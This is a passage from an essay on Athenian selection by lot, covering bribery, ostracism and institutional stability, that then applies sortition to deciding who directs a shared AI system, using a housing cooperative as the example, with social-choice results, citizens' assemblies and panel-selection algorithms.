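Taylor suggests that it would have been hard to persuade enough people in a large Assembly to raise their hands for a particular man, and that an election was seldom worth the trouble. Anyone spending money on the Assembly could use it better to influence a decree. An Athenian could also become powerful by speaking well, whereas Roman politicians had to hold junior offices before they could stand for higher ones.

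The best-known story of a rigged vote concerns an ostracism. Between 417 and 415 the Athenians exiled the politician Hyperbolus, allegedly because his rivals Nicias and Alcibiades had joined forces to save themselves. Such a plan could have worked. If 2,000 citizens wanted to exile Nicias and another 2,000 wanted to exile Alcibiades, each leader could have asked half of those voting against the other to write down Hyperbolus instead. Hyperbolus would then have received 2,000 votes, and Nicias and Alcibiades 1,000 each.

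But Taylor is cautious about the story. Plutarch, who gives the fullest account, was unsure which politicians were involved, and writers of the time seem to have thought that Hyperbolus deserved to be ostracised. One modern historian thinks the plot was a rumour invented to explain an unexpected result. Even so, the rumour shows that Athenians thought an alliance of leaders could swing a vote.

Archaeologists have also found 190 potsherds with Themistocles' name written on them, apparently by only fourteen people. His enemies may have prepared them to hand out at an ostracism, but nobody used them, and Hansen doubts that an organised group was behind them.

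This evidence weakens the claim that the lot saved Athens from electoral bribery, because the Athenians seem to have had little of it even where they voted. A defender of the lot could answer that elections were unimportant because they filled so few posts. If voters had chosen several hundred magistrates and the whole Council every year, political groups might have found it worthwhile to organise for elections. This is a fair reply, but the Athenians never tried such a system.

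### Other reasons for Athens' stability

*Selection by Lot and Democracy* describes the lot as working successfully at Athens for almost two centuries. The democracy was durable, with only two short interruptions, but several other Athenian institutions could have limited factions.

Owen and Smith warn against crediting the lot alone. They think Cleisthenes designed his mixed tribes to break up aristocratic alliances and the networks of dependants around powerful families. The tribes also had this effect on elected posts, since each tribe originally supplied one general. Owen and Smith also stress the short terms of office and the limited powers of the bodies chosen by lot.

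The settlement at Nakone, which made "brothers" of former enemies, shows how useful such mixing could be. Demont describes how the arbitrators, from the city of Segesta, went on to divide the rest of the citizens into groups of five in a similar way. The lot was part of the remedy for faction here, but it did not select officials.

The draw alone also did not guarantee that enemies would end up together. If the arbitrators had put all sixty partisans' names into one urn and drawn them in pairs, about fifteen of the thirty pairs would have been men from the same side. They prevented this by using separate urns, just as Cleisthenes ensured that every tribe was mixed by dividing Attica into regions. In both cases people decided beforehand which groups to mix. The inscription does not show whether the peace at Nakone lasted.

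The effects of ostracism are harder to separate from those of the lot, because the Athenians held their first ostracism only about a year before they began to choose the archons by lot. If rivalry among leading families declined after that, either change could have been responsible. But ostracism was probably not essential, since the Athenians did not use it again after they exiled Hyperbolus, and the restored democracy lasted eighty years without it.

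Pay may have mattered as well. The historian Paul Millett argues that jury pay made ordinary citizens less dependent on rich patrons such as Cimon. Nicholas Jones objects that patronage survived in the countryside, and points out that Cimon's deme, Lakiadai, lay outside the city. Taylor replies that Lakiadai was less than four kilometres from Athens, so its members could easily have walked in to earn their pay. If Millett is right, pay reduced the number of followers a rich man could rely on, both in bodies chosen by lot and in elections.

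The Assembly probably had the largest effect, because it gave ambitious men somewhere else to compete. Politicians fought over war, taxes and alliances in front of thousands of citizens, and prosecuted each other in the courts. Frequent accusations of bribery in both suggest that the lot did not remove faction and corruption from Athenian politics, though it may have helped to keep them out of routine administration.

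### The missing comparison

Historians know of no city that had Athens' mixed tribes, short terms, pay and powerful Assembly but elected its Council and magistrates, so they lack the comparison they would need to measure the effect of the lot. Comparing officials within Athens is not a good substitute, because the elected and allotted ones had very different powers. A foreign state had much more reason to bribe a general than an inspector of weights, so more accusations against generals would not show that elections encouraged bribery. The secretaryship did change from election to the lot, but Taylor finds it difficult to see why anyone would have rigged the vote for a post with so little political power.

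Other cities used the lot too. Headlam mentions Syracuse and Tarentum, and notes that Athens required its allies to use the lot when it made them adopt democracy. He also believed that many oligarchies had used it before the Persian Wars, and Malkin and Blok discuss allotted offices in both oligarchies and democracies. But historians know far less about the internal politics of these cities than about those of Athens.

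The Syracusans began to choose their magistrates by lot around 412, after defeating an Athenian invasion. In 405 Dionysius, whom they had elected general during a war with Carthage, made himself tyrant. Choosing ordinary officials by lot did not stop a popular commander from seizing power, though an attack on a city is a severe test of any constitution.

Owen and Smith note that later Italian republics such as Florence and Venice introduced the lot as a defence against factions and unstable coalitions. This makes it more plausible that the Athenians had a similar aim, but the Italian cities had different institutions and were trying several remedies at once.

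Bribery would be hard to measure even with a better comparison, because convictions are a poor guide to the number of crimes. Headlam cites a story from the speechwriter Antiphon about the treasurers who handled the tribute of the Athenian empire. One year the Athenians executed all but one of them for embezzlement, and only later discovered that they had been innocent.

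## What would Athenian practice imply for choosing by lot who directs a shared AI?

Suppose a housing cooperative with 1,000 members uses one AI system to schedule repairs, set rents and pay builders. Some members want it to repair the oldest flats first, while others want it to keep rents low. Somebody has to give the system its instructions, and the members could use a lot to settle who does. There are three main ways to do this:

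- Single lasting draw: one person or group gets permanent control of the system.
- Repeated draws: a new draw decides who has control after each fixed term, such as a year.
- Drawn panel: a group chosen by lot writes or reviews the instructions, while other people run the system.

So far, organisers have tried only advisory panels chosen by lot. Giving control of an AI system to the winner of a draw, permanently or for a term, exists only in theory, although researchers have tested related rules on data about people's preferences.

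### Letting one person decide

A random dictatorship is a rule that picks one person at random and does what that person wants. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analyse it in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* as a way to align an AI system, which means making it behave as people want. Each person reports their preferences, and the system follows those of the person drawn. Nobody gains by lying, because a report has no effect unless the person who made it is drawn, and an honest report then gets that person what they want.

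In the model, a single draw is equivalent to a fresh draw for every question because each person gets the same average benefit from either. For a minority, though, the results can be very different. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 members want better wheelchair access, and the AI makes 1,000 decisions that affect access. With a fresh draw each time, they would get their way about 50 times. With a single lasting draw, they would have a 5 per cent chance of always getting their way and a 95 per cent chance of never getting it.

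Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much worse a random dictatorship can be than the best choice for everyone together. The worst cases arise when a small group cares very strongly about something that most people mildly oppose, since the draw will usually pick someone from the majority. The researchers found no such extreme conflict in real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. But among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, random dictatorship left some worse off than if the system had chosen at random.

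*Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) reaches a milder conclusion. It treats people and options as points on a map, where an option is worse for a person the farther away it is. It shows that if one randomly chosen person decides, the expected total distance from everyone to the chosen option is at most about three times the total for the best option. The results differ because measuring losses as distances on a map limits how far one person's losses can exceed everyone else's.

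A low average loss can still include a small chance of a very bad outcome. Suppose 99 of 100 people lose nothing under plan A and two points each under plan B. The last person loses one point under either plan and happens to pick B. The group loses one point in total under plan A and 199 under plan B. Random dictatorship has an expected loss of 2.98 points, just under the limit of three times the loss under the best option. But there is a 1 in 100 chance that the group gets plan B and loses 199 times as much as it would under plan A, and if the draw is permanent, it can't replace that plan with a later draw.

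Ordinary chatbots may already depend on something like a draw. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusting the model to fit the choices raters make between pairs of answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the resulting model gives people the same average benefit as picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. The company that recruits the raters therefore decides who has a chance of influencing the answers, much as Athenian law decided who could enter a draw.

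### Lotteries over answers

Some proposals use a lottery to choose an answer rather than a person. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing standard RLHF with a voting rule that gives each possible answer a probability. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other set would beat, on average, in a majority comparison.

For example, suppose Ana ranks red above blue above green, Bob ranks green above red above blue, and Carla ranks blue above green above red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red, so no colour beats both of the others. The maximal lottery gives each colour a one-third chance.

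A maximal lottery gives a minority no chance of getting its answer when one answer wins a majority against each of the others. If three people out of five put blue first and two put red first, a maximal lottery always picks blue, while a random dictatorship picks red 40 per cent of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues see this as an advantage because they want the system to respect the majority. They have tested their method in controlled experiments with language models.

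*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an option closer to a repeated draw. Developers can train several versions of a model, each fitted to a different part of the population, and choose one at random to answer each question. This can preserve a range of views, but nobody holds office, and the developers still control all the versions.

### Panels that give advice

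Proposals for panels usually concern AI policy in general rather than the control of one system. Fortune (2023) published a proposal for a global assembly to agree on the limits of AI and local assemblies to write more specific policies. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly on AI and society to the British government.

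Two recent panels provide some practical experience. In November 2025, forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists their twenty proposals, which included creating a federal AI office and labelling work made by humans. They also wanted to limit how much AI systems could decide on their own.

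The second panel was closer to the cooperative's problem, because it considered how one organisation should use AI. Twenty-nine residents of Snohomish County in Washington State spent about forty hours over three weekends in spring 2026 drawing up recommendations for the county administration, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Like the Swiss residents, they could recommend rules but not impose them.

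These panels show that randomly chosen people will spend several days on the subject and can agree on proposals, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if a panel had real power. Owen and Smith suggest that panels may have escaped outside pressure partly because they have had little influence, and expect interest groups to try harder to manipulate them if they gain more.

### How the proposals compare with Athens

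| | Athenian offices filled by lot | Single lasting draw | Repeated draws | Drawn panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Mostly narrow tasks; the Council prepared decisions and juries judged cases | All of the system's instructions | All of the instructions for one term | Advice so far; could include approving or rejecting instructions |
| Term | Usually a day to a year | Permanent | From one question to several years | A few days so far |
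| Number drawn | Usually ten; 500 for the Council; 201 or more for a jury | One person or group | One person or group at a time | 29 and 40 in the recent cases |
| Checks | Examination before, votes and inspections during, audit after | Could include an examination before, but there is no end of term to trigger an audit | Could include all the Athenian checks | Quotas before; officials decide afterwards what to adopt |
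| Undoing mistakes | The Assembly, a court or the next board could often do it | Depends on the holder | The next holder can do it, if the draw still takes place | Officials can reject the advice or a later panel can revise it |

Athens never gave anyone lasting political power through a single draw of lots. Even the commissioners of the Panathenaic games served only four years. Owen and Smith likewise find no precedent for a powerful political body chosen by lot without regular rotation.

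Drawing a new director by lot repeatedly seems closer to Athenian practice than a single draw, but mainly because each term would be short. The director could change everything the AI did, whereas an allotted market inspector in Athens could only enforce a few rules. If directing the AI requires the kind of judgement for which the Athenians elected their generals, their practice counts against giving the job to one person chosen by lot, even for a year.

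The cooperative could copy Athens more closely by dividing the job. One board of ten could direct repairs and another could oversee payments, while a meeting of all the members could overrule both. This would also reduce the harm if the lot chose unsuitable people.

A panel that reviews the system's instructions has the best Athenian precedent. In the fourth century, the Athenians drew Legislative Boards from the yearly pool of 6,000 jurors to decide on proposed laws. Owen and Smith describe how the members heard arguments for and against a proposal, then voted without discussing it among themselves. A board might sit for only a day. The cooperative could let anyone propose a change to the AI's instructions and have a new panel accept or reject it after a similar hearing.

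Writing a shared AI's instructions is a larger power than approving them. Owen and Smith find no example of a body chosen by lot that was effective at setting the agenda. This seems too strong, since the Athenian Council was chosen by lot and helped prepare the Assembly's business. But the Council had 500 members, and the Assembly could overrule it.

Few modern panels are nearly as large as the Athenian Council of 500. A group with 45 per cent of the candidates has about a 21 per cent chance of a majority on a panel of forty, compared with about 1 per cent on the Council. The size of the population makes little difference. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the panel size needed to come close to the population's best choice depends on the number of options and the accuracy required. They also point out that there is always some chance, however small, that a simple random draw will produce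 the worst possible panel.

### What if the winner refuses to leave?

Rotation works only if the draws continue. If a group holds 50 of the cooperative's 1,000 tickets, or 5 per cent, and a draw is held every year for twenty years, the group has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of winning at least once.

If the group gives up control at the end of each term, it will direct the system for one year in twenty on average, and the other members can correct its mistakes the following year. If it instead tells the system to ignore anyone else's instructions as soon as it wins, and no other group does the same, it has a 64 per cent chance of being in control after twenty years. It can expect to hold power for nearly eight of those years.

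A single lasting draw would have given this group only a 5 per cent chance of permanent control. Repeated draws give it many chances to win, so they are much more dangerous if one group is determined to keep power and nothing can stop it. If every group would do the same, the first winner would keep control, just as it would after a single lasting draw.

Safeguards have to be very reliable to change this. If they stop nine out of ten attempts to keep control, the group still has about a 9.5 per cent chance of succeeding within twenty years. They would have to stop about 95 per cent of attempts to reduce that risk to 5 per cent, the same as with a single lasting draw.

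Athenian magistrates had colleagues, narrow tasks and audits, which would have made it hard for them to stay in office like this. Such checks did not stop the armed oligarchs of 411, but those men needed many accomplices. Someone directing the cooperative's AI might need hardly any if the AI also kept the membership list, ran the draw and controlled the bank account. Other people would have to control all three and be able to replace the AI's instructions without that person's permission.

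### The case for a lot

Choosing by lot may still be better than fighting for control. Rival groups could damage the system while trying to seize it, or use up so many resources that even the winner would have preferred a lottery. The strongest group might also win and never allow another contest. By comparison, even a single lottery with a permanent result would give a group with 5 per cent of the tickets a real chance of control.

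The losers of a draw have to accept the result, and they have less reason to break the agreement if they can try again in a year than if a single draw settles the matter permanently. This is a good reason to prefer repeated draws if the members can make sure that each holder leaves when the term ends.

Choosing by lot can also encourage compromise before the draw. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) consider how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is right. They imagine a parliament in which theories the person finds more likely get more delegates. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. They call this proportional chances voting and argue that it resists the tyranny of the majority.

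The same rule could work for the cooperative. Suppose 60 per cent of the members want to spend all the spare money on repairs and 40 per cent want to spend it all on lower rents. Each side values its own plan at 100 points, the other side's at zero and an even split at 70. Under majority rule, the larger side can get its 100 points without compromising. If a lottery decides instead, and each side's chance of winning matches its share of the members, the larger side can expect 60 points and the smaller side 40, so both do better by agreeing to split the money.

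Unlike Newberry and Ord's imaginary delegates, real groups can hide their aims or refuse to accept the result. A real lottery also gives dangerous minorities the same kind of chance as harmless ones. If 1 per cent of members wanted the system to cut off a neighbour's heating, a fresh draw for each of 1,000 decisions would let them decide about ten times. The Athenians could use a man's examination to reject him if they distrusted him. The cooperative could instead forbid certain instructions, whoever won the draw. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a similar limit for training, a minimum level of welfare for every person, and find that a stricter minimum lowers average welfare.

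### Choosing a panel today

Like the Athenians, modern organisers mostly depend on volunteers, but far fewer people volunteer. The EPFL AI Center sent invitations to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Only 734 people answered its questionnaire, and 177 of them, about 2.5 per cent of those invited, were willing and able to attend all four days. The organisers drew the forty members from these volunteers.

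Education and politics affected who volunteered. University graduates made up 44 per cent of the people who replied but 49 per cent of the volunteers, while the share of people on the political right was 11 per cent among those who replied and 7 per cent among the volunteers. These figures probably understate the skew, because nobody knows the views of the 90 per cent who never replied. The organisers suspected that the technical subject had put some people off.

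Organisers try to correct such gaps with quotas, which set how many members must come from each group. For the same reason, the EPFL AI Center gave volunteers different chances of being drawn, and graduates ended up with 37.5 per cent of the seats. The Athenians similarly reserved Council seats for each deme, but they had no quotas for education or political opinion.

Quotas give people a reason to lie about themselves. Suppose a panel of forty must include exactly ten people without a degree, and only ten of the 200 volunteers lack one. All ten are certain of a place, while each graduate has about a 16 per cent chance. If one graduate claims not to have a degree, their chance rises to 91 per cent. Lying about one's deme would have been harder in Athens, where neighbours knew each other.

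The selection method can make this problem worse. Leximin, a method discussed in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024), raises the lowest chances of selection as far as the quotas allow. But a volunteer who can guess which traits are scarce may be able to guarantee a seat by claiming to have them. Minimax keeps the highest chances down but may leave many people with no chance. Baharav and Flanigan's own rule, Goldilocks, limits both problems and came close to the best possible result in most of the real cases they tested. A larger pool of volunteers also reduces the benefit of lying.

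Even if everyone has a fair chance, a selection program may choose from only a few possible panels. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out in *Maximally Random Sortition* that this can make some volunteers' chances depend heavily on whether others are chosen, much as the rows of the kleroterion did. Their program, MaxEntropy, instead gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems, but it gives individual volunteers less equal chances than methods designed to equalize them.

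De Azevedo and Gölz note that an unpredictable draw makes bribery harder. But the unpredictability protects a panel only until the organisers choose its members. Athenian jurors went straight from the draw to the trial and voted the same day, whereas the Swiss panel had almost two weeks between its two weekends. If such a panel controlled a valuable AI system, a company would have time to find its members and offer them money.

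A computer draw is also harder for onlookers to follow than one made with a kleroterion. Organisers can publish a numbered list of possible panels, usually 1,000, and draw one in public. Volunteers can then check their own chances. Someone who appears on 250 of the 1,000 panels has a 25 per cent chance of serving.

Members may still drop out before the panel meets. In data from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) found higher dropout rates among young people, racial minorities and people with the least education. The Athenians drew substitutes by lot, whereas Assos and colleagues estimate who is likely to drop out and choose the substitutes who would best restore the quotas.

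### Where the comparison fails

Modern panels are too small to give most citizens a turn in office. At least a third of the Athenians who reached thirty probably served on the Council at some point. In a city with a million adults, a new panel of forty every year would include only 2,000 people in fifty years, equal to 0.2 per cent of today's adults. The cooperative has only 1,000 members, so if it chose forty each year and nobody served twice, all of them would have a turn within 25 years.

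Athenian officials also worked more slowly than an AI system can. The Council checked their accounts ten times a year, which was useful when a board made a few decisions a day. The cooperative's system might pay hundreds of builders before anyone noticed a bad instruction. Its members would need limits on what the system could do without approval, as well as an audit at the end of the term.

An AI system can affect people who are excluded from the draw, as Athenian officials affected women, metics and slaves. The cooperative could treat all its members equally and still ignore its builders and the families waiting for a flat.
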